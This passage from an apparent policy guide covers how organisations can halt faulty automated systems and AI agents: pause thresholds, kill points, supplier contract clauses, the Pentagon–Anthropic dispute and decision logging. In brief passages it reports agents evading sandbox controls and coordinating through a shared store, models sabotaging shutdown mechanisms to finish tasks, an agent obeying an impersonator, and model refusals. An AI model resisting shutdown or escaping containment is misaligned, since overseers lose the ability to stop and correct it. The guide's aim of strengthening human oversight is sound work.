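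The thresholds also show which default to adopt. Suppose one alert in ten is genuine. If the earlier version is available, the 10% chance of a fault is above the 2% threshold, so the office should suspend the system at every alert and investigate afterwards. If manual processing is the only fallback, 10% is below the 24% threshold, so the system should keep running while staff check. OpenAI's rule fits this logic, since a false alarm delays some research, while missing a real problem may let agents break into another company's computers.

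The calculation has two weaknesses. Nobody in the office knows on the first day that the fault affects 25 payments, so the duty manager has to guess its size as well as its probability. The delays from manual processing also grow the longer the suspension lasts. Over five days, 600 more claims join the queue each day, and the delays add up to 600 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 9,000, even before the office starts to clear the backlog. If the fault is real, its harm over the same five days equals 12,500 delays, so the threshold rises from 24% to 72%. With the earlier version it rises only from 2% to 6%. A manual fallback may therefore be good enough to justify a day's halt to look for the fault, but not a long repair.

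### Protecting the person who stops

A manager who orders a suspension causes 600 visible delays and can be identified as responsible for them, while one who lets the system run may never hear about the harm, or can share the blame with the supplier. We would therefore expect managers to stop systems less often than they should, and the evidence suggests that this is the case.

Airline pilots are a good test because they have the authority to stop, training in how to do it and a rule for when to do it. A pilot whose approach to the runway is unstable should abandon the landing and go around. A 2017 study for the Flight Safety Foundation, cited by Perez, found that pilots do so in only about 3% of such approaches. The industry has responded with automated warnings that are hard to ignore.

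Many construction and energy companies give every worker stop-work authority, a standing permission to halt a job that looks unsafe. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, a 2018 study by David Weber and colleagues, examines what helps and hinders its use. Jop Havinga and colleagues argued in 2021 that workers seldom see a choice between stopping and continuing, and instead change how they do the job and carry on. Studies like these explain workers' reluctance to stop better than they measure how common it is, but the reasons they identify would also apply to a caseworker with a queue of claims.

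There is some evidence that reminders help. After the death on the escalator in Somerville, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the emergency button. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time someone pressed the button within about two minutes. This is only one case, and news of the death, which many riders must have heard, could also explain the response.

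The office can reduce the reluctance by bearing the consequences of a halt itself. Its written policy should rule out discipline for anyone who stops the system on reasonable grounds, judged by what they knew at the time, even if the system turns out to have worked properly. The delayed claims should not count in that person's performance figures. London's railway byelaws offer a workable limit to this protection, since they penalise people who activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". That test would protect a caseworker who misread a spreadsheet, but not someone who halted a whole city's payments out of spite.

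If the trigger has occurred and the duty manager decides not to suspend the system, the manager should record the reason. Otherwise, only managers who suspend it have to explain their decision. The policy should not hold a duty manager responsible for failing to suspend a system if the manager had no working means of doing so. That would make the manager what the researchers Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who absorbs the blame for a machine without having real control over it.

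### Where a stop takes effect

In the example, only the supplier can disconnect the system. The office may still be able to limit what the system does if it controls something the system acts through. Perez identifies six points at which someone can halt a running AI agent. Each stops the agent only partly, and different organisations usually control different points.

| Point | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong after a halt there |
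|---|---|---|
| The model, which generates new output | The model's provider | Other software may still carry out instructions already issued |
| Interfaces to tools and services | The deployer | The agent's program may retry, or use another tool or route |
| The server running the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
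| The processors underneath | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they run |
| The power supply | The utility or data centre | The power cut may corrupt the logs |

Perez does not claim the list is complete, and the case of OpenAI's agents adds another item. The agents used the shared software store as a message board, so blocking that channel would have cut them off from one another.

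Halting the agent at any of these points does not undo what it has already done, such as sending messages, placing orders, making payments or altering records. In the example, even a fully effective suspension at the end of day 20 would leave 500 people without their money. The stop order therefore needs to include an instruction to find and restore the payments that the system has stopped since the update.

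The best place for the office to stop the system is probably its connection to the payment system, if the office runs the payment system itself. With that connection blocked, the supplier's software would keep producing decisions, but they would have no effect, and the office could compare them with its own staff's decisions. Before relying on this, the office has to check whether decisions can take effect by other routes. For example, the system may also send a file to the bank every night, or have another company post letters telling claimants that their payments have ended.

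A halt can be more effective if the system's instructions take effect after a delay. Perez proposes that the law require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effect, during which an authorised person can step in. If the office held every payment stop for a day before applying it, a suspension would also protect the last 25 claimants. But the office would pay people for an extra day when stopping their payments was correct.

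Telling an AI agent to stop is a poor substitute for these controls. Perez cites experiments in which some leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most became more likely to resist when the researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. The tests were artificial, and resistance was much less frequent in more realistic scenarios. But agents can also be too compliant. Perez reports that one agent shut down, erased its files and gave up its administrator rights at the request of a stranger who had changed his display name to the owner's. The control should therefore be outside the agent, where the agent cannot alter it, and should check the identity of whoever uses it.

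Cutting the power first may destroy the records needed to explain the fault, so it is usually better to cut off the agent's access to other systems, copy the logs and then shut down the rest.

### The precedent from trading firms

Financial markets faced this problem before most other industries because trading software can lose large sums before anyone understands what is happening. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost about $460 million in about 45 minutes.

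The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in an order the following year. Knight had installed new code on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. A signal meant for the new code instead activated an obsolete function on that server, which kept sending out orders after the customers' orders had been filled. The system made more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

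Knight had almost none of the seven steps in place. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that pointed to the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no adequate written procedure for such an emergency, so its engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started the obsolete function on those servers too and increased the losses.

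In the United States, brokers with access to a market were already subject to SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, which requires them to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. Brokers must generally keep these controls under their "direct and exclusive control". The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule, and the firm paid $12 million to settle the case.

EU law is more explicit about stopping a system. RTS 6, a 2017 regulation in force since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in direct contact at all times with someone who does. The firm must also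 be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorder in the market.

These rules address two weaknesses in the benefits office. A broker may not leave its emergency controls entirely to a software supplier, as the office has done, and RTS 6 requires that a firm's compliance staff can always reach someone with access to the switch, even on a Saturday. However, the kill function cancels only orders that are still waiting, so it would not have reversed Knight's completed trades. If the firm had been slow to use it, most of the loss would have remained.

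### Preparing the fallback

The pause calculation depends more on the fallback than on anything else the office controls. If the office can return to an earlier version that leaves only 50 claims waiting, it is reasonable to stop on slight suspicion. Saving money on manual staff makes a pause harder to justify. If the office cut its manual capacity from 400 claims a day to 200, 800 claims would have to wait and the threshold for pausing would rise from 24% to 32%.

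Knight's experience shows that returning to old software without testing it first can be dangerous. The benefits office should keep the previous version and its settings ready to run, and test them against current rules. If benefit rates changed on the same day as the faulty update, the previous version would calculate every payment at the old rate. The fallback also needs to be independent of whatever failed, because an earlier version on the supplier's servers would be no use if those servers were the problem.

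Perez suggests planning for a defined minimum service, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments, instead of trying to restore everything. For the office, this means deciding beforehand which 400 claims come first. Claims from people with no other income would be an obvious choice.

### Conditions for restarting

Pressure to restart begins as soon as the queue grows, so the office should write the conditions for restarting while the system is working. OpenAI's new incident plan requires an assigned owner for the decision to restore an activity, just as it does for the decision to pause one. Earlier, the company had resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July after blocking the flaw that its agents had exploited, but before it understood why they kept looking for such routes. The next day, agents reached the internet through another flaw.

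Aviation regulators asked for more before the 737 MAX flew again, and the office can do the same on a smaller scale. The supplier should explain what caused the fault, and the repaired version should be tested on both the 500 affected claims and claims the supplier has not seen. Staff who decide 400 claims a day during a five-day suspension will produce 2,000 of these unseen claims, each with a human decision to compare with the system's.

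Returning the system to use in stages limits the damage if the repair has failed. The office might give it 100 claims on the first day and have staff check every payment it stops. The original fault affected 25 claims in 1,000, so it would cause two or three wrong stops in 100 claims if it were still present. A system with that fault would still have about an 8% chance of making no wrong stops in 100 claims, but less than a 1% chance in 200.

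### Rehearsing the stop

A rehearsal should begin with a call to the duty manager at an awkward hour and end when staff have confirmed, in the payment system, that no more decisions are taking effect. Asking the supplier whether the system has stopped is not enough. The exercise shows how long a halt takes and whether the passwords work, and it may reveal that a deputy has left the organisation.

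Running on the fallback for half a day would delay about 300 claims, but the office would learn whether its staff can decide 400 a day, the figure on which the whole pause calculation rests. Regular drills may also make stopping the system less alarming for the manager.

### How US agencies have followed a rule to stop

The US government has tested a written duty to stop on a large scale. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which gave civilian agencies a year to put minimum safeguards around "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety, so a federal benefits system that stopped payments would qualify. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. If a high-impact use lacks these safeguards,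 the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

This rule applies when a safeguard is missing, not when a system produces a harmful result. A system with complete paperwork could wrongly stop 25 payments a day without triggering the rule, at least until the agency's monitoring found the fault. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard in writing if the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations.

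For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline of 3 April 2026. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs kept 90 high-impact uses in operation and retired four others or returned them to development. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.

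Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Department of Energy did this with two AI assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency with a records system. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor published an updated inventory. Almost no agency used a waiver, perhaps because a waiver must be justified in writing and renewed every year. Reclassifying a system also requires a justification, but it removes all the duties at once.

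Some of the new labels may be right, since an assistant that drafts emails seldom decides anyone's rights. But the share of uses labelled high-impact varies more between agencies than their work would suggest. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found two among nearly 450 at the Department of Health and Human Services, compared with 59% of those at Veterans Affairs. The reporters could not tell whether the health department had misclassified any uses, and the department did not answer their questions. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

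An agency may keep using an AI system even when it agrees that a required assessment is missing. The inspector general for tax administration examined five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) choose its cases, and found that two had no documented impact assessment. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that both of the inspector's recommendations concerned documentation. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline to complete them or stop using the systems.

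The controversy over Grok's images of women and children tested whether US agencies would halt a system because of its behaviour. Branch, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued at the time in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that agencies had both the authority and the obligation to suspend it. The argument about authority is strong, since an agency can stop using software it has bought. The obligation is more doubtful, because the memorandum requires an agency to discontinue only high-impact uses that lack the proper safeguards, and many uses of a general chatbot are not high-impact. Grok stayed in use, and the defence secretary announced that the Pentagon would bring it into its networks.

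An organisation that writes a similar rule for itself can make it harder to avoid. Someone outside the team that runs the system should approve any change to the system's classification, and the rule should require suspension when the system gives wrong results, as well as when documents are missing.

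## Putting both powers in the contract with the supplier

An organisation's own rules do not bind its supplier. The benefits office can name a duty manager and set a trigger for suspension, but only the supplier can disconnect the system. If the contract gives the office no right to suspend the system, the supplier can treat the duty manager's call as a request and refuse.

The office still has to answer for the stopped payments, because claimants have rights against the office, not against the company that wrote its software. Banks are in the same position. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, explain that banks generally get their AI from other companies. The vendor therefore often has the power to spot a problem, take the system offline and report it, while the bank answers to the regulator. A named owner inside the bank has no real authority unless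 the contract grants it, and older software agreements typically don't.

Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, so they have a reason to stress the problem. But the legal point is sound, since a supplier owes its customer only what it has agreed to or the law requires. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, about 72% named either kill switch protocols or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area they felt least prepared for. In Nextgov/FCW's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, the attorney Arthur Sidney makes a similar argument about federal agencies, warning that an agency with weak contract terms "may be buying functionality while surrendering control".

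### What a notice period costs

Suppose the contract lets the office halt the service only with 30 days' notice. Staff find the fault at the end of day 20 and the office gives notice that evening, so the system stops at the end of day 50. At 25 a day, it has by then wrongly stopped 1,250 payments, compared with 500 if the office could have halted it at once. The supplier also keeps deleting logs once they are 30 days old.

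| Notice required | System stops at the end of | Payments wrongly stopped | Logs of the fault already deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 20 | 500 | None |
| 7 days | Day 27 | 675 | None |
| 30 days | Day 50 | 1,250 | Days 1 to 20 |
| 90 days | Day 110 | 2,750 | Days 1 to 80 |

With 30 days' notice, the office loses the logs of exactly those 500 payments that made it ask for the halt.

Even if the office blocks the system's connection to the payment system in the meantime, it may still owe the supplier a minimum monthly fee. It would then pay for both the idle system and the staff doing that system's work.

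### Eight clauses

The table sets out what the office could ask its supplier to accept.

| Clause | What the supplier agrees to do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate suspension without penalty | Stop the system within an hour of the duty manager's instruction, without proof of a fault, and charge nothing while it is off | The fault continues through the notice period, or the cost of stopping makes the manager hesitate |
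| Rollback | Keep the previous version ready and restore it within a day | Manual processing is the only fallback, so 600 claims a day wait instead of 50 |
| Notice of changes and incidents | Announce every update in advance, and report faults and unusual complaints within a day | Staff don't connect the stopped payments with an update they never heard about |
| Usable records, free of charge | Supply logs in a format that the office's own software can search | Staff limit their requests to save money, or get documents they cannot analyse |
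| Preservation on notice | Stop deleting logs on the day the office asks | The log from day 1 disappears on day 31, while the parties argue |
| Access for outsiders | Let the office pass records to regulators, courts, auditors and the claimants concerned | The supplier cites confidentiality, and the office cannot defend or correct its decisions |
| Subcontractors | Bind every company that runs the system or stores its logs to the same terms | The supplier agrees to keep the logs, but its hosting company deletes them |
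| Handover on exit | Deliver the logs, with an explanation of their format, before deleting its own copies | A claimant sues after the contract has ended and nobody has the evidence |

The supplier will probably object most to the first clause, because a customer could halt the system just to save money. A reasonable compromise is to waive fees for the first two weeks of any suspension, and after that only if the investigation finds a fault. The duty manager can then act on suspicion, and the supplier loses at most two weeks' fees if the investigation finds no fault.

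Charges for records can also discourage an investigation. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu limited how much audit data the Post Office could request each year without paying more. If the benefits supplier charged €20 for each claim's record, the records of the 500 wrongly stopped claims would cost €10,000. The office would have to pay more than that, because it would also need the records of rightly stopped claims to tell which were which.

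### Two sets of published terms

A public body can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a schedule that it can attach to its main contract. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document, not its official position. They largely follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but a buyer can adopt them now, before those requirements apply. It can also use them for software outside the Act's definition of AI, which would suit a benefits system built on fixed rules.

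The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has a newer clause that took effect on 19 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it, so it would not cover a benefits system without such a model. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its ordinary regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to follow. Under GSA's general rules, set out in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), contracting officers may add new terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", which means offering the contractor something in return. Many older contracts may therefore never include the clause.

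FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes the American wording on suspension: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." The June draft had allowed suspension only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which would have let a contractor argue that it had addressed them. GSA dropped that limit in the final version, even though it softened other parts of the clause after criticism from industry.

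The EU clauses give the buyer no express right to suspend the system. Instead, article 7 repeats the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". As under Article 20 of the Act, the supplier must correct a system that does not conform, but the supplier decides whether it conforms. A buyer that finds a defect through an audit must give the supplier a reasonable time to fix it.

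The EU clauses therefore secure the ability to stop the system, while the American clause secures the authority to do so. GSA's contractors must provide only "commercially reasonable means" for human intervention, which is a looser requirement than a stop button. An office writing its own contract should include both the American right to stop the system and the European requirement for a stop button. It should also specify the fees, since the EU clauses leave the main terms on payment and liability to the main contract, a gap that *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* also highlights.

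The EU clauses also leave the required level of accuracy blank for the buyer to fill in, and the office could write its trigger there. If the office leaves it blank, the supplier can argue that 25 wrong stops in 1,000 claims is within normal performance.

**Logs.** Under article 5 of the EU clauses, the supplier must keep the system's logs for the whole contract and hand them over at the end "without delay". Real-time access is optional. In the example, the supplier would keep logs for years instead of deleting them after 30 days, at no additional fee unless the parties agree on one. The duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under its control based on the Agreement", so the contract has to state that the supplier controls them, even on rented servers. Since the logs contain claimants' personal data, data protection law may require the office to set a shorter period, in which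 case it also needs the preservation clause.

The American clause is weaker on this point. It makes the government the owner of its data and requires contractors to support export in open or standard machine-readable formats, but Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the definition of the model's outputs excludes metadata and logs. An agency that relied on ownership could get the text of every decision without the record of which version produced it. A separate provision partly makes up for this. When a system works through intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps it records and an administrative audit trail.

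The US General Services Administration's AI clause requires a contractor to give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the language model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The contractor must also report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until it is resolved, and preserve evidence for 90 days. FedScoop reports that the contractor has seven days to report a material change that worsens the system's performance.

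That last duty comes closest to covering the faulty benefits update. If the supplier had given notice at the end of day 7, an office with a right to suspend the system could have done so after 175 wrong stops instead of 500. But a supplier can only report a deterioration it has noticed, and in the example its engineers see nothing unusual. The 72-hour rule probably would not help either, because it concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and an updated system can make bad decisions without leaking or losing data.

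Advance notice of every update helps even when the supplier has not recognised its own mistake. It is most useful if the office can also try the new version. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the American clause's combination of notice, access to the successor model and tests the buyer runs itself. If the benefits office had run a past day's 1,000 claims through the update beforehand, it would have found about 25 wrong stops before anyone lost money. Urgent security fixes cannot wait for such a test, so the contract should let the supplier install them immediately and tell the office the same day.

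Being able to test a new version does not mean the office can return to the old one. The EU clauses do not require the supplier to keep earlier versions, and a supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to keep them once that company retires the model. Before the office relies on a version as its fallback, it should ask how long that version will remain available.

The EU clauses let the buyer or an independent auditor inspect the supplier's premises, interview its staff and publish the conclusions, but the buyer may audit only once per calendar year or after a substantial modification. If an office used its audit in March and a fault appeared in June, the supplier could dispute whether the office was entitled to another. The contract should allow an extra audit after any suspension, and should state that confidentiality does not prevent the office from answering a regulator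 or a court.

The American clause binds subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the system. An earlier draft assigned duties according to each company's role. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued during the consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The clause covers a hosting company that stores the logs, but it can miss a developer that supplies a model without handling the customer's data, even though that developer may know the most about the model's faults. Legal 500 notes that the main contractor remains responsible even if it does not control the underlying model, so it needs its own agreement with the developer to learn about changes in time.

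At the end of an American contract, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. This protects confidentiality, but if the officer forgets about a pending complaint, the contractor could destroy the evidence. The EU clauses avoid this problem by requiring the supplier to hand over the logs first.

A small benefits office may not get all of these terms. Zava warns private buyers not to assume that they have GSA's bargaining power. If the supplier refuses most of these terms, the office should press for a daily copy of the logs and control over its own connection to the payment system. The office could then investigate and halt the harm without the supplier's cooperation.

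### When the supplier can switch off the customer

A supplier can also halt a system that its customer still needs. It may do so over an unpaid bill or an alleged breach of its terms of use, or because a government orders it to, as when Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026.

Under the EU clauses, a dispute over the supplier's fee for an audit does not entitle the supplier to suspend its obligations. The office should extend this rule to every dispute about money. It should still allow the supplier to stop the system in response to a danger, because the supplier may be the first to discover one. A supplier that found the faulty update and disconnected it at the end of day 5 would have saved 375 payments.

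A sensible contract therefore sets different rules depending on why the supplier wants to suspend the system. If the system is causing harm, the supplier may stop it immediately but must call the duty manager, keep the logs and restore the earlier version. In a dispute over fees or terms of use, the supplier must continue the service long enough for the office to find a replacement, perhaps 90 days.

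### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court about how much control a supplier may keep over a customer's AI. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, which allowed the department to exclude its products from defence contracts.

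The Pentagon mainly argued that Claude might refuse to work when lives depended on it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department pointed to two episodes. In one, researchers at an agency put questions to Claude that the model declined to answer. In the other, Anthropic claimed that an operation the military might carry out would breach the company's terms of use. Anthropic responded that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the department's authority and violated its constitutional rights. It also argued that the law required a finding of malice, which the secretary had not made.

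On 27 August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, while the statute in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA also required malicious intent.

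The appeals court asked only whether the secretary's decision was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case involved national security. Its ruling is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would have disabled the military's systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

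Even so, the Pentagon had a legitimate concern about refusals. A contract can bar a supplier from cutting off access or installing updates without consent, but a model's trained refusals remain in the copy that the customer runs. The customer can discover them only by testing the model on its own tasks before relying on it. A ban on supplier control would also defeat the purpose of Anthropic's limits, since a supplier with no say over use cannot prevent a use it considers dangerous. Neither ruling settles the political question of whether a private company or the government should decide which uses are too dangerous.

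By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, but the FASCSA designation remained in force. The California court's permanent injunction still blocked the other designation. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), defence contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

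National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that agencies could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the agencies' needs. A contractor could then lose access to a model because of a dispute between its supplier and the government, no matter how good its contract with the supplier is. It can reduce that risk by keeping a fallback that runs on a different company's model.

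## Keeping records that can reconstruct a decision

A contract can require a supplier to hand over its logs, but that helps only if the logs explain the decisions. A good test is whether a stranger, such as an auditor or a court's expert, could use the records alone to show why a particular decision was made. The office can try this in advance by giving a colleague from another department the records of a randomly chosen stopped payment.

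To pass, the records need to contain:

- the input, both as the system received it and as the system read it;
- the version of the software and of any model inside it;
- the settings and thresholds in force;
- the output;
- what any person saw and did;
- the time of each step;
- the action that followed.

### A log entry for one stopped payment

Suppose the faulty update makes the benefits system read some yearly incomes as monthly ones. A claimant's employer reports that she earns €7,800 a year, which is €650 a month. The income limit for the benefit is €1,200 a month, so she should be paid. The table shows the log entry for her claim, first complete and then without the version.

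| Field | Complete entry | Entry without the version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 20417 | 20417 |
| Time of decision | Day 14, 10:42:07 | Day 14, 10:42:07 |
| Input as received | Employer's letter: "€7,800 a year" | Employer's letter: "€7,800 a year" |
| Input as the system read it | Income of €7,800 a month | Income of €7,800 a month |
| Version | Software 8.3, letter-reading model 12 | – |
| Settings | Income limit of €1,200 a month | Income limit of €1,200 a month |
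| Output | Over the limit, stop payment | Over the limit, stop payment |
| Human involvement | No caseworker saw the claim | No caseworker saw the claim |
| Action | Cancelled the €410 payment due on day 15 | Cancelled the €410 payment due on day 15 |

With the complete entry, the stranger can run the same letter through version 8.2. If that version reads the income as €650 a month and continues the payment, the update caused the error. The stranger can then search for every other payment that was stopped because version 8.3 misread a yearly figure.

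Without a record of the version, the office can still see the misreading but cannot trace its origin. The system may have been misreading yearly incomes long before day 1, in which case the office owes money to far more than 500 people. The date of a decision does not establish which version made it, because a supplier may update its servers one at a time. On the morning of Knight Capital's trading losses, one of the firm's eight servers was running different code from the other seven.

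Losing the input as received would be worse, because the entry would then show an income of €7,800 a month against a limit of €1,200, and the stop would look correct.

The log field that records human involvement matters most where caseworkers approve the system's output. If it records only "approved", an investigator cannot tell whether the caseworker checked the claim carefully or approved it by reflex. If the log also records when the caseworker opened and closed each claim, the investigator might find 200 approvals in ten minutes.

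Re-running a claim works well with software that always gives the same answer to the same input, but a language model often gives different answers because it usually chooses its words partly at random. An investigator could run the claim 100 times and find that the model recommends a stop in 30 of them, but only the logged output shows what it did on day 14. If the developer has retired that version of the model, the investigator cannot re-run the claim at all.

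### What AI agents add

An agent works through many steps, so its final output shows little about how it reached a decision. Suppose the office used an agent that read claimants' letters, queried the tax register and sent instructions to the payment system. An investigator would need a record of each of those tool calls, including the values the agent sent and the answer it got back. The investigator would equally need the agent's own instructions as they stood at the time, which a log that only points to the current version can't provide once someone has edited them.

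After an incident, a security team typically wants to know which documents the agent read, which messages it sent, under whose authority and with what approvals, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), designed for such questions, links each tool call to the session, the agent's plan at that moment, the permission it used, the model and agent versions, and the version of the policy that allowed the call. With these entries, an investigator could find, for example, every call that used a particular permission after the agent changed its plan.

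*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. These logs can help investigators decide where to look, but they are weaker evidence than records of tool calls because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect why it acted.

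Investigations also fail when records are spread across several systems with nothing connecting them. If the office, its supplier and the tax authority each keep a log, an investigator may have to match entries by time. A thousand claims in an eight-hour day is about two a minute, so if one clock runs a minute fast, the investigator could match a tax record to the wrong claimant. An identifier that follows the claim between systems solves this and can also show which records are missing. The Singapore Consensus gives the job of keeping the trail coherent to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents. If the supplier operates it, the contract should include this responsibility.

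### The whole process around a decision

Even a perfect entry for the stopped payment would not explain why the supplier released an update that confused years with months. Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh address this problem in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* by treating a decision as a process that begins when an organisation commissions a system and continues through its consequences to any investigation. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which judges examine how a public body reached its decision. Cobbe and her colleagues think the same broad view would help in private companies, even if those companies are not held to the legal standards for public bodies.

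In the benefits office, their approach would call for records at four stages:

| Stage | Records to keep | What they could reveal about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, the office's requirements, who approved the purchase | Whether anyone set a limit on wrongful stops |
| Building and updating | Test data, test results, who approved each release | Whether the supplier tried version 8.3 on letters with yearly incomes |
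| Deciding | The log entries, caseworkers' actions and reasons | Which payments the system stopped, and on what figures |
| Consequences and investigation | Complaints, corrections, reports to the supplier | When the first claimant complained and what staff did about it |

Organisations often conceal such information deliberately, but Cobbe and her colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", in which nobody records the organisational side because nobody realises it will matter.

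Recording everything would create other problems, because reviewers can miss what matters in a mass of irrelevant material, and an organisation can deliberately bury them in it. Incomplete records can also lead investigators to blame the wrong people. If the office logs every click by its caseworkers while the supplier does not log system versions, an investigation will probably find fault with the caseworkers. The framework therefore starts from the people who will review the records. A claimant needs the figures used to decide her claim, an auditor needs totals, and a court may need to know who approved the update.

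The organisation under review still largely decides what to write down. A supplier that expects a lawsuit may write its test reports with a judge in mind. Automatic logs are harder to shape in this way, so it helps to have both logs and reports.

### The unfinished standards

The EU AI Act gives little guidance on what a log should contain. Article 12 states what logs are for, such as detecting risks and monitoring a system in use. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for benefits systems.

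Technical standards should eventually fill the gap. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing ISO/IEC 24970 on logging in AI systems, and their European counterparts have been preparing prEN 18229-1, which refers to it. If the EU formally accepts the European standard, authorities will presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers.

National bodies voted on the draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), from November 2025 to February 2026, according to its cover. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, while the European text had only reached enquiry, when national bodies comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists the European draft as not yet harmonised with the Act, so following it brings no presumption of compliance.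 The first standard that the European bodies published in support of the Act covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, July 2026).

VDE's summary of the December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 suggests that the standard will help only partly with a fault like the one in the example. The draft calls for logging during routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention, and for entries that link to the system's design and data flows. But the log contents it specifies in most detail concern technical errors, such as error codes, failed operations and repeated attempts. Version 8.3 produces none of these, because it reads a letter, compares two numbers and stops a payment without any technical error.

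The standard is also meant to be used with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, so what gets logged will depend largely on which risks the provider foresees. A supplier that did not expect the system to misread an income may see no reason to log the letter. VDE adds that the draft sets no fixed format, so two suppliers could both follow it and produce logs that the office cannot combine. Until the standards are finished, and probably afterwards, the contract should include the buyer's own list of fields to log.

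### Protecting records from alteration

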